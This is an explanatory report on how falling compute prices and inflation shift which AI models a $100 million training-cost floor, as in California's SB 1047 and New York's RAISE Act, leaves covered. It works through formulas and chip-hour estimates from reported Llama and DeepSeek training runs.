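# How falling compute prices and inflation change what a $100 million AI training-cost threshold covers

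## The $100 million floor beside the 10^26 threshold

A training-cost threshold limits an AI law to models that cost more than a set amount to train. The best-known example was in California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to place safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that much computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. New York's legislature then put the same two numbers into its own bill.

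The 10^26 threshold is a fixed number of operations, but the price of performing them changes. If computing gets cheap enough, a training run of that size will cost less than $100 million, and the dollar floor will then exempt models that the operation count alone would cover. SB 1047 also raised the floor each year with inflation, and a higher floor exempts more models.

### What 10^26 operations are

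An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, uses numbers that can have fractional parts, and an integer operation uses whole numbers. Both kinds counted toward the threshold in SB 1047.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs text through the model and repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model predicts the text better. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). By that rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. Eight billion people each doing one operation per second without a break would need about 400 million years to do that many.

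SB 1047's 10^26 threshold was a total number of operations, but the bill also had a threshold for speed, and people often write the two alike. The speed threshold was in its definition of a "computing cluster", which triggered duties for companies that rent out machines and started at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would finish 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach only part of their chips' peak speed, so the job would take longer.

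The main advantage of a compute threshold, a legal test based on the number of operations used in training, is that it can be applied before a model exists. SB 1047's first duties required developers to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol before training began. Nobody can test a model at that stage, but its developer knows roughly how much computing the run will take. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill's targets as models so advanced that nobody yet knew of one, and put 10^26 operations at roughly ten times the computing used for any model at the time. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* pointed out that President Biden's executive order on AI had already used the same number.

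The committee did not treat the operation count as a measure of danger. In its analysis, it acknowledged that a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day be able to cause a catastrophe. It also acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and that in five years it could make no sense to test them rigorously when models a thousand times larger existed. In either case, someone would have to change the threshold.

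### The definition, clause by clause

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August 2024. The authoritative version is the enrolled bill, which both houses passed and sent to the governor, published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). For the period until 2027, it defined a "covered model" as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", where the cost of that quantity exceeded $100 million.

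The $100 million cost floor applies to the computing used for training, so researchers' salaries and the price of training data do not count towards it. A model has to pass both the cost floor and the threshold of 10^26 operations. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations that costs $90 million is not covered, and neither is a run of 5 × 10^25 operations that costs $150 million.

The bill priced training runs at the "average market prices of cloud compute", which is computing rented, usually by the hour, from a company that owns the machines. Several of the largest AI developers own their data centres, but the bill priced their runs as if they rented. This put owners and renters on the same footing and left less room to manipulate reported costs. But the bill did not specify which chips, contract lengths or providers to include in the average, and rents differ widely across all three.

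The enrolled bill used compute prices at "the start of training". An earlier version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended on 5 June, used "at the time of training", which is vague for a run that lasts several months while rental prices change. With a single date, a developer with a plan for the run can calculate its cost in advance and know whether it exceeds the threshold.

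The bill also left the cost to be "reasonably assessed by the developer" and provided for no official table of compute prices. This would not have helped a developer well above the threshold, but one close to it could have chosen among several defensible price averages, and the Attorney General would have had to show that the choice was unreasonable.

The floor was also to be indexed to inflation. From 1 January 2026, it would be adjusted each year using the California Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers and rounded to the nearest $100. The section on consumer prices covers how much that adds in a year. The index tracks what households pay for things like rent and food, which can move in the opposite direction from the price of AI chips. The drafters wrote "the dollar amount" in the singular, which fitted the June text, but by August the same subdivision contained a second amount.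 They presumably meant the adjustment to apply to both.

That second amount applied to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, had made a new covered model and became responsible for it. The main floor starts to exempt models when the price of compute falls to $1 per billion billion operations, which is $100 million divided by 10^26. The fine-tuning floor starts to do so at about a third of that price, 33 cents, which is $10 million divided by 3 × 10^25.

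The maximum penalties also depended on the market price of compute. For violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the market cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Cheaper compute would therefore have lowered the maximum fine for a run of a given size, as well as removing some runs from the law's coverage.

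### The change of June 2024

Until June 2024 the definition contained no dollar figure. It covered any model that met either of two tests. The first was the count of 10^26 operations. The second was in effect a capability test, and it covered any model trained with enough computing that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on the usual benchmarks as a 10^26 model of 2024. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of fewer operations, so a standard fixed at the 2024 level would have covered smaller and smaller runs. How firmly the drafters meant to fix it is unclear. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* recorded an agreement to strike the words "in 2024" as a leftover from earlier drafting, but they were still in the text when the June amendment removed the whole test.

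The amendment of 5 June replaced the performance test with the cost floor and required a model to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, where meeting either test had previously been enough. Wiener had announced the change at a town hall event, saying he did not want to cover startups or people who build smaller models, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill, told the same audience that the definition aimed at "a very narrow group of developers", companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. They were responding to critics who, according to MultiState, expected many models to pass 10^26 operations before long and feared that the performance test would catch small developers whose models merely kept up.

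A dollar figure answers that worry in a way that a count of operations cannot, because few people have any feel for 10^26 operations, but everyone can see that a company with $100 million to spend on one training run is not a struggling startup. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) told its readers that the training cost was now the key figure to watch. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who supported the bill, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the price of 10^26 operations would probably drop below $100 million within the year. A later section takes up this dispute.

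### What the state could adjust

Two weeks after the amendment, the Assembly committee proposed a way to keep the definition current. Under the enrolled version, the Government Operations Agency, a state department, was to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the compute thresholds for new models and for fine-tuning. It had to consider how much computing had gone into models that experts had found dangerous, the thresholds used in federal rules, and input from academics, industry and open-source developers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the deadline, 10^26 stayed in place until it acted.

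SB 1047's definition for 2027 and later let the agency set the number of operations but repeated the $100 million figure in the statute. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, states twice that the agency could change the compute thresholds but not the monetary ones.

Because a model had to pass both tests, the agency could widen the law by lowering the compute threshold only while 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. If compute became cheaper than that, the agency could only narrow the law. Suppose that $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and the agency decides that smaller models have become dangerous. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 changes nothing, since every run below 2 × 10^26 still costs too little to count. Raising it to 5 × 10^26 immediately exempts models between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26.

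The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if the price of a 10^26-operation training run fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm. The committee also presented the fixed amount as a reassurance to industry, because it was "baked into the definition" and only the legislature could change it. A floor that no regulator can lower protects small developers from a zealous agency, but it also leaves the agency unable to adjust the threshold when prices fall.

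### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on 29 September 2024, partly because of how it selected models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether a threshold should be based on the cost and number of computations or whether the state should assess a system's actual risks. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention the falling price of compute, and his objection would have applied to the compute threshold even without the dollar floor.

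A year later he signed a successor, also by Wiener, that kept the 10^26-operation threshold but dropped the $100 million cost floor. The text of the law, on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) toward that total. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, including those of affiliates. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes.

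New York came closer to enacting a lasting floor. Its RAISE Act originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as quoted in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill. The developer was again to assess this cost from cloud compute prices, this time using published market prices. The act also set cost tests for companies. A "large developer" was one that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

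Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with the $100 million test still in it, though she and the legislature had already agreed on amendments, which the National Law Review described at the time. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 8 January, and it became law in March. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amended version drops the cost test for models and matches California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also gives a definition based only on the number of operations. The cost floor was on New York's statute book for about three months, and the amended act takes effect without it on 1 January 2027.

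As of late 2026, neither California's law nor New York's uses a training-cost floor, though legislators elsewhere could still copy the older wording. Of the two earlier floors, SB 1047's is more fully drafted because it specifies a price basis, a date and an index. That makes it the better one for examining how a fixed dollar floor affects a threshold set at a fixed number of operations.

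## Theory: how a falling compute price moves the legal line

At any given price of compute, SB 1047's two tests combine into one effective cut-off, the number of operations a training run needs before the law covers the model. The cut-off stays at 10^26 operations while compute is expensive and rises once compute is cheap enough.

### The effective cut-off

Call the cost floor F and the market price of one operation c. A run of N operations costs N × c dollars, so it costs more than the floor only when N is greater than F/c, the number of operations that F dollars will buy. N must also be greater than 10^26. Lawyers call a test of this kind conjunctive, because a model has to pass both parts, and the larger of the two numbers sets the line:

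effective cut-off = max(10^26, F/c)

When compute costs more than $1 per billion billion operations, $100 million buys fewer than the 10^26 operations set by the compute threshold. Every training run that passes the compute threshold then also costs more than $100 million, so the cost floor doesn't change which models the law covers. Below that price, the cost floor determines the cut-off, and the number of operations needed to reach it doubles each time the price halves.

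Until the crossing point, when 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the 10^26 requirement alone determines which models are covered. When the dollar floor first appeared in the bill, thezvi wrote that this requirement was "effectively" dead and that the compute minimum for a covered model would begin to rise. That is true only after the crossing point.

Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), estimated the cloud cost of a training run by multiplying its chip-hours (one chip used for one hour) by the rental price at the time. The price of one operation, c, is therefore a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of operations it performs in that hour. It falls when rents fall or when chips get faster. If rents rise by 30 percent but new chips do twice as much work per hour, c still drops by 35 percent.

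### When the crossing comes

Let C be today's cost of 10^26 operations, and let g be the yearly gain in price-performance, which is how much more computing a dollar buys each year. After t years the same run costs C/(1+g)^t. Setting that equal to F and solving for t gives:

time to the crossing point = ln(C/F) / ln(1+g)

The gain has to be measured in nominal dollars, because the law compares a market price in the dollars of the day with a dollar amount in the statute. A floor that rises with inflation brings the crossing somewhat closer. The section on consumer prices shows by how much.

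Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $200 million today, that price-performance improves by 45 percent a year and that the floor stays at $100 million. The cost of 10^26 operations then falls to the floor after ln 2 / ln 1.45, or about 1.9 years. Five years after that, $100 million buys 1.45^5 times as much compute, or about 6.4 × 10^26 operations. The law would then exempt a model that used six times the compute threshold.

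| Years from now | Market cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | 0.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | $138 million | 0.7 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1.9 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $66 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 5 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 6.9 | $16 million | 6.4 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

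These inputs are only illustrative, and the section on chip purchase prices gives measured values of g. A slower gain of 20 percent a year would double the wait to 3.8 years.

The starting cost matters at least as much. In early 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, roughly estimated it at $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chip (quoted by thezvi). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also used $70 million, based on a rental price for Nvidia's H100 chip that it called rather optimistic. With g at 45 percent, a cost of $110 million puts the crossing three months away. At $70 million the logarithm is negative, so the crossing happened almost a year ago and the cut-off is already 1.4 × 10^26. In Clark's estimates, the choice of chip alone therefore determines whether the floor has any effect yet.

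The state agency could have delayed the crossing by raising SB 1047's compute threshold, because a larger training run costs more. In the example, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations costs $1 billion today, and that cost falls to $100 million after 6.2 years. Raising the threshold to 5 × 10^26 would therefore have let the compute threshold determine which models were covered for four more years, but it would have exempted every model below that level in the meantime.

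The bill's separate test for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, has a later crossing point. At the example's starting price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $60 million, and that cost takes 4.8 years to fall to $10 million. But from year 1.9 on, the main $100 million floor exempts some of the models that people might fine-tune. The fine-tuning test applies only when the starting model is covered, so it no longer applies to fine-tuned versions of those exempt models.

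### Which models drop out

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to keep a compute threshold current. Legislators can fix a number and have a regulator update it, or write a rule that moves the number automatically, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. A conjunctive test works as a fixed number until the crossing and as an automatic rule afterwards, but that rule moves with compute rental prices rather than with the compute used for the largest models.

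As Heim and Koessler point out, cheaper compute changes only how many developers can afford to train a model of a given size. It does not make the model safer. Models that fall below the rising cut-off are therefore at least as capable as models of the same size that the law covered a year earlier, and probably more capable, because training methods also improve. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a given amount of compute achieves what would have taken 2.8 times as much a year earlier, so even a pure compute threshold loosens by that factor each year in terms of performance. After the crossing, the floor in the example multiplies this by 1.45, so the strongest exempt model improves each year as if its compute had grown about fourfold.

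*Certified Safe* says that a regulator in this position will want to raise the compute threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it so that dangerous models are still covered. A dollar floor raises the compute threshold as compute gets cheaper, without anyone deciding that the smaller models are harmless.

The rising cut-off releases the tier of models below the largest, but the largest stay covered. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, much faster than a cut-off that rises by 45 percent a year. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

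A falling compute price exempts only models whose training has not yet started, because later price changes would not have altered a model's status once its training had begun. In the example, a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations that starts today costs $300 million, so the law covers the model. A run of the same size starting in four years costs $68 million and falls outside the law, although it probably produces the better model.

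A fixed date also gives a developer just above the line a reason to wait. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations that costs $120 million today would cost just under $100 million in six months. Few leading companies would delay a model by six months to avoid a safety protocol, but a company training a cheaper model some way behind the leaders might.

### When compute gets more expensive

The cut-off depends only on the price at the start of a run, so it can fall again if the price rises. Suppose the price of 10^26 operations has fallen to $80 million, which raises the cut-off to 1.25 × 10^26. If the price then rises by 10 percent, the cut-off drops to about 1.14 × 10^26. A rise of 25 percent or more returns the cut-off to 10^26 and reverses the crossing. The cut-off can't fall below that, because the compute threshold still applies.

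The price rise needed to reverse the crossing grows with time. With g at 45 percent, a rise of 45 percent is enough one year after the crossing, but the price has to more than double after two years and increase more than sixfold after five. A reversal is therefore plausible in the first year or two and hard to imagine later. Cloud rents rose in 2026, and the section on rental prices covers whether they rose enough. A price that hovers around $1 per billion billion operations could also cross the line several times, so there may not be a single crossing date.

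The rule on starting dates applies whether compute prices fall or rise. A model whose training began while compute was cheap stays exempt after prices rise, even if an identical run started a month later would be covered.

### Other ways of combining cost and compute

New York's legislature copied California's design, which covers a model only if it exceeds both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, counts only the final training run, priced at the start of training, and has no clause for inflation. The worked example, which uses a fixed floor, therefore fits the New York text better than California's.

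The same text also covers models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or on its output. These count if the larger model is itself a frontier model and the smaller one's compute cost more than $5 million. There is no operation count here, so there is no crossing to wait for. At $2 per billion billion operations the cut-off for a distilled model is 2.5 × 10^24, and at $1 it is 5 × 10^24. (Cooley's summary treats the $5 million as a minimum for developers, but in the text that passed it applies only to distilled models.)

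Two bills in other states used cost alone. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), introduced as HB 3506, applied to anyone who had trained a model with at least $100 million of compute at "prevailing market prices of cloud computing". The cut-off is then F/c, which rises from the first day. In the example it starts at 5 × 10^25, half of SB 1047's, and the two are the same from the crossing onward. The Illinois bill does not specify which date's prices apply. If prices at the time of training apply, a developer who once qualified stays covered, but if current prices apply, a developer could drop out years later only because the old run would cost less to repeat.

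The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) settles that question by pricing compute at the time the developer used it. It defines a large developer as one that has trained a single model costing at least $5 million and has spent at least $100 million across all its models over the past 12 months. Suppose a company trains ten models in a year, each with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $90 million. Michigan's bill covers the company because its total is $900 million. New York's 2025 text does not, because none of the ten counts as a frontier model and only spending on frontier models is included in the total. But because Michigan counts only the past 12 months, a company that does the same amount of training every year will eventually fall below $100 million as prices drop.

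California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act set their training thresholds in computing operations only, so the price of compute does not move them. A falling price still brings more developers over the threshold. The heavier duties need not apply to all of them, because New York also adopted California's revenue test for developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

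A law can also cover a model that passes either test. The cut-off is then the smaller of the two numbers, min(10^26, F/c). Until the crossing, this rule also covers expensive models below 10^26, though fewer of them as compute gets cheaper. It always covers models above 10^26. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate triggers of this kind, for policy reasons discussed later.

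An Illinois bill uses an either-or test to grant a benefit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, the developer of a frontier model is not liable for mass-casualty harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it has published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A model counts as a frontier model if it uses more than 10^26 operations or has a compute cost above $100 million, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* also reports. Cheaper compute would therefore end the protection for models below 10^26 operations once their cost fell to $100 million or less, while models above 10^26 would keep it. Under a cost test alone, the larger models would also lose protection once their cost fell that far. The bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on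 18 February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

| Design | Effective cut-off | Effect of cheaper compute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests, imposing duties | max(10^26, F/c) | None before the crossing, then loses models | SB 1047; RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
| Cost only, imposing duties | F/c | Loses models from the first day | Illinois HB 3506; Michigan HB 4668, using a yearly total |
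| Compute only, imposing duties | 10^26 | Loses no models; more developers reach the line | SB 53; RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
| Either test, imposing duties | min(10^26, F/c) | Loses costly models below 10^26 until the crossing; keeps every model above it | Recommended by Casper and colleagues |
| Either test, granting a benefit | min(10^26, F/c) | Withdraws the benefit from costly models below 10^26 until the crossing | Illinois SB 3444 |
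| Cost only, granting a benefit | F/c | Withdraws the benefit from the first day | None of these bills |

When crossing the threshold brings a benefit, developers also have an incentive to estimate their costs high rather than low. Under SB 1047, a company near the threshold would have preferred a low market price, while under SB 3444, a company with a model below 10^26 operations would want the highest figure it could defend. The Illinois bill gives the company wide discretion because it doesn't define "compute cost" or say whether to use cloud rental prices or the developer's own spending on chips and electricity.

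## What calculations and reported training runs show about chip-hours

Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so the cost of 10^26 operations depends on how many hours a chip needs to perform them. In March 2024, Jack Clark calculated that they would take about 35 million hours on Nvidia's H100. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have published enough about two of their training runs to check his figure. At the speed those runs achieved, 10^26 operations would take about 80 million hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $70 million by Clark's calculation, which is below SB 1047's $100 million threshold, but about $160 million at the observed speed.

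### Clark's estimate

The number of chip-hours follows from three quantities:

chip-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the number of operations per second the chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. The figure 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, started from the H100's peak speed at 8-bit precision, about 2,000 trillion operations per second. That is double its 16-bit peak, because using fewer bits for each number makes the arithmetic faster, though coarser. He assumed 40 percent utilisation, a little below the 46 percent Google claimed for its PaLM model. That leaves 800 trillion operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour, so 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million at $2 an hour.

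Clark then multiplied the cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", which brought it to $104 million. Without the multiplier, the run would fall below the $100 million threshold. SB 1047 left unclear whether to count it, because the bill based cost on the quantity of computing used to train the model and included nothing about hours lost when machines fail.

The H100's peak speed is easy to overstate. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but this assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros, which generally doesn't help in training. Clark therefore halved the figure. Using the printed figure would give 17 million chip-hours and a cost of $35 million.

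For the older A100, which cannot do 8-bit training, Clark assumed a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, 60 percent utilisation and a rental price of 80 cents per chip-hour. On those assumptions, the run would take about 148 million chip-hours and cost $119 million, slightly more than the $110 million that thezvi quoted. Clark described the 60 percent figure as "anecdata", and it looks high. At the 40 percent he assumed for the H100, the A100 run would take 223 million chip-hours and cost $178 million.

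Clark's two estimates therefore assume different numerical precision as well as different chips. If the H100 also works at 16 bits, its peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, and at 40 percent utilisation 10^26 operations take 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour that costs $140 million, or $211 million with Clark's multiplier for mishaps. Switching from 8 to 16 bits therefore raises the estimate more than the multiplier does.

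### The Llama and DeepSeek runs

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, reports that the run used 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta's model card, a short technical summary published with the model, lists 30.84 million H100 hours. The run therefore averaged 1.23 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. At this rate, 10^26 operations would take 81 million chip-hours.

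The same figures imply an overall utilisation of 35 percent. During the run, Meta measured 38 to 43 percent, or 380 to 430 trillion operations per second on each chip. At a steady 400 trillion, training would have taken 26.4 million chip-hours, about 4.4 million fewer than the model card lists. Stoppages probably account for much of the difference, since Meta reports only that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. Some of the rest may be fine-tuning, which the operation count leaves out.

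Clark's 40 percent was therefore a good guess for the speed of a 16-bit run in progress. His multiplier of 1.5 was too high for this run, where the listed hours are about 1.17 times the ideal. Applying the multiplier to Meta's 81 million hours would also count the stoppages twice.

DeepSeek used mostly 8-bit arithmetic for its V3 model, so its run is the better test of Clark's main estimate. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only some of its parameters, 37 billion out of 671 billion. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter used per token, that makes 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

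DeepSeek's main training stage would take 81 million chip-hours if scaled to 10^26 operations, the same as Meta's. Including the later stages, which brought DeepSeek's actual total to 2.788 million hours, raises the scaled figure to 85 million. Clark's method would have given 35 million at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation.

The rule of six leaves out some of the work, mainly attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the full figure at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion by the rule. At the higher figure, the DeepSeek-V3 run comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, and scaling its main stage to 10^26 gives 72 million chip-hours. For Llama the choice of count hardly matters, because the paper's figure for that model is less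 than 1 percent above the rule's.

At $2 an hour, 81 million hours cost $162 million. With the earlier example's gain of 45 percent a year, the crossing point is 1.3 years away starting from that cost, but about a year ago using Clark's figure. Differences in converting operations into hours can therefore account for more than two years of the disagreement about when the floor takes over, even at the same rental price.

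### Why 8-bit training did not halve the hours

DeepSeek's run reached only 17 to 20 percent of the H800's 8-bit peak, depending on how one counts the operations and hours. The peak applies to a chip that only multiplies 8-bit matrices, and DeepSeek's chips also did a lot of other work.

DeepSeek's engineers used 8-bit arithmetic for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation, but kept attention and several smaller components at 16 or 32 bits because rounding errors there could spoil the training. The H800 also adds up the results of 8-bit multiplications with limited accuracy. In one test this produced errors of nearly 2 percent, so the engineers regularly moved partial sums to a slower but more exact part of the chip.

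Communication between machines also took up some of the chips' capacity. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parts that process a token may sit on different machines, so the data has to travel there and back. DeepSeek found that moving this data would take about as long as the calculations. Its engineers ran the two at the same time and set aside 20 of each chip's processing units to handle the traffic. To save memory, the chips also repeated some calculations instead of storing the results, and the rule of six does not count these repeats.

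A simpler model gains more from 8-bit arithmetic. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests of Llama 405B on 576 to 2,304 H100s in Nvidia's own cluster. Utilisation was about 54 percent at 16 bits and 43 percent at 8 bits. The chip's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits, so training still ran 1.6 times as fast. At these rates, 10^26 operations take 52 million H100-hours at 16 bits and 33 million at 8 bits.

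The 8-bit result is slightly better than Clark's assumption, so his figure of 35 million chip-hours is achievable on this hardware. But these were benchmarks on a well-maintained cluster at most a seventh the size of Meta's, and they do not include the failures that occur during a run lasting months.

Utilisation also depends on when a model is trained, because software improves. Patel and Nishball also measured the training speed of GPT-3, an older model with 175 billion parameters, on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilisation on the same chips rose from 29.5 to 39.5 percent at 8 bits and from 34 to 54 percent at 16 bits. Clark assumed 40 percent at 8 bits about nine months before the benchmark reached roughly that level.

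### How far a smaller run can be scaled up

Scaling up a reported run assumes that each chip works as fast in the larger run as in the smaller one. For Llama the increase is modest, because 10^26 operations is only 2.6 times the number used to train it. Meta's 16,384 chips would need almost seven months at the same overall speed, which is long but possible.

Performing 10^26 operations would take about 30 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would need four and a half years to do this, so a developer would have to use many more chips, and larger clusters tend to be less efficient. When Meta expanded its cluster from about 8,000 chips to 16,000, utilisation fell from 43 to 41 percent because each group of chips had a smaller batch of text to work on.

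More chips also mean more failures. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours, and a single faulty chip could force the whole job to restart. If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, the job would be interrupted every half hour. Midday heat also slowed Meta's chips, causing speed to vary by 1 to 2 percent over the day.

Better software reduces the chip-hours needed. If Meta had trained Llama at the 54 percent utilization that Patel and Nishball later reported for 16-bit work, with the same share of time lost, 10^26 operations would take about 62 million chip-hours instead of 81 million. Their 8-bit benchmark, adjusted for the same share of lost time, gives 39 million. A fair range for a competent H100 run is therefore about 40 to 80 million chip-hours. The lower end assumes that 8-bit training keeps its benchmark speed on a much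 larger cluster, which neither of the two disclosed runs demonstrates.

Scaling does not account for the experiments that precede a run. DeepSeek stated that its total excluded earlier research and trials of designs and data. A developer's total computing budget therefore covers more than these hours, but the narrower figure is closer to what SB 1047 would have priced.

### Blackwell chips

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, includes the GB200 and the GB300. Nvidia rates each GB200 chip at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, two and a half times the H100's peak, and at twice that rate for 8-bit operations. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations would take 28 million chip-hours at 16 bits or 14 million at 8 bits.

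A faster chip also costs more per hour. Patel and Nishball calculated that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 to buy and run, so it has to be at least 1.6 times as fast to break even. To do that against their 8-bit H100 benchmark, a GB200 has to finish 10^26 operations in about 20 million chip-hours, which requires 27 percent of its 8-bit peak. That is easy to reach with a simple model on a reliable machine, but it is well above the share of peak that DeepSeek got from the H800.

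In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that reliability problems had so far kept anyone from completing a large training run on GB200 racks, which join 72 chips through a copper backplane that often developed faults. They expected the software to improve considerably by the end of that year. The price of useful compute may therefore not fall as soon as a new chip launches, because for its first months the chip may deliver fewer useful operations per dollar than the one it replaces.

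### Training at 4 bits

Blackwell chips can also do arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so rounding errors can ruin training. To limit these errors, Nvidia's NVFP4 format divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and stores a more precise scaling factor for each block.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this format and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 percent for the 8-bit model. It did somewhat worse on coding, which the researchers thought might be noise. *Quartet II* (2026) continues work on the format with a method meant to make 4-bit training more accurate.

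By the rule of six, the Nvidia run used about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the compute threshold. The run is good evidence that 4-bit training can work over trillions of tokens, but weaker evidence that it would work for a model a hundred times more expensive.

The saving in hours is also smaller than the peak speeds suggest. At 4 bits, the GB200's peak is four times its 16-bit speed and the GB300's is six times. But training failed when the researchers used 4 bits in all of the model's linear layers, which do most of the matrix multiplication, so they kept 16 percent of those layers at 16 bits. If every layer involves the same amount of work, training on a GB200 takes 0.16 + 0.84/4, or 37 percent of the 16-bit time, which makes it 2.7 times as fast. On a GB300, it is 3.3 times as fast. These are upper limits calculated from peak speeds, because the researchers concentrated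 on accuracy rather than running time. Attention, which also stayed at higher precision, and communication between chips would reduce both gains further.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can raise the number of chip-hours again. In this kind of training, the model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the answers, which the model does one token at a time.

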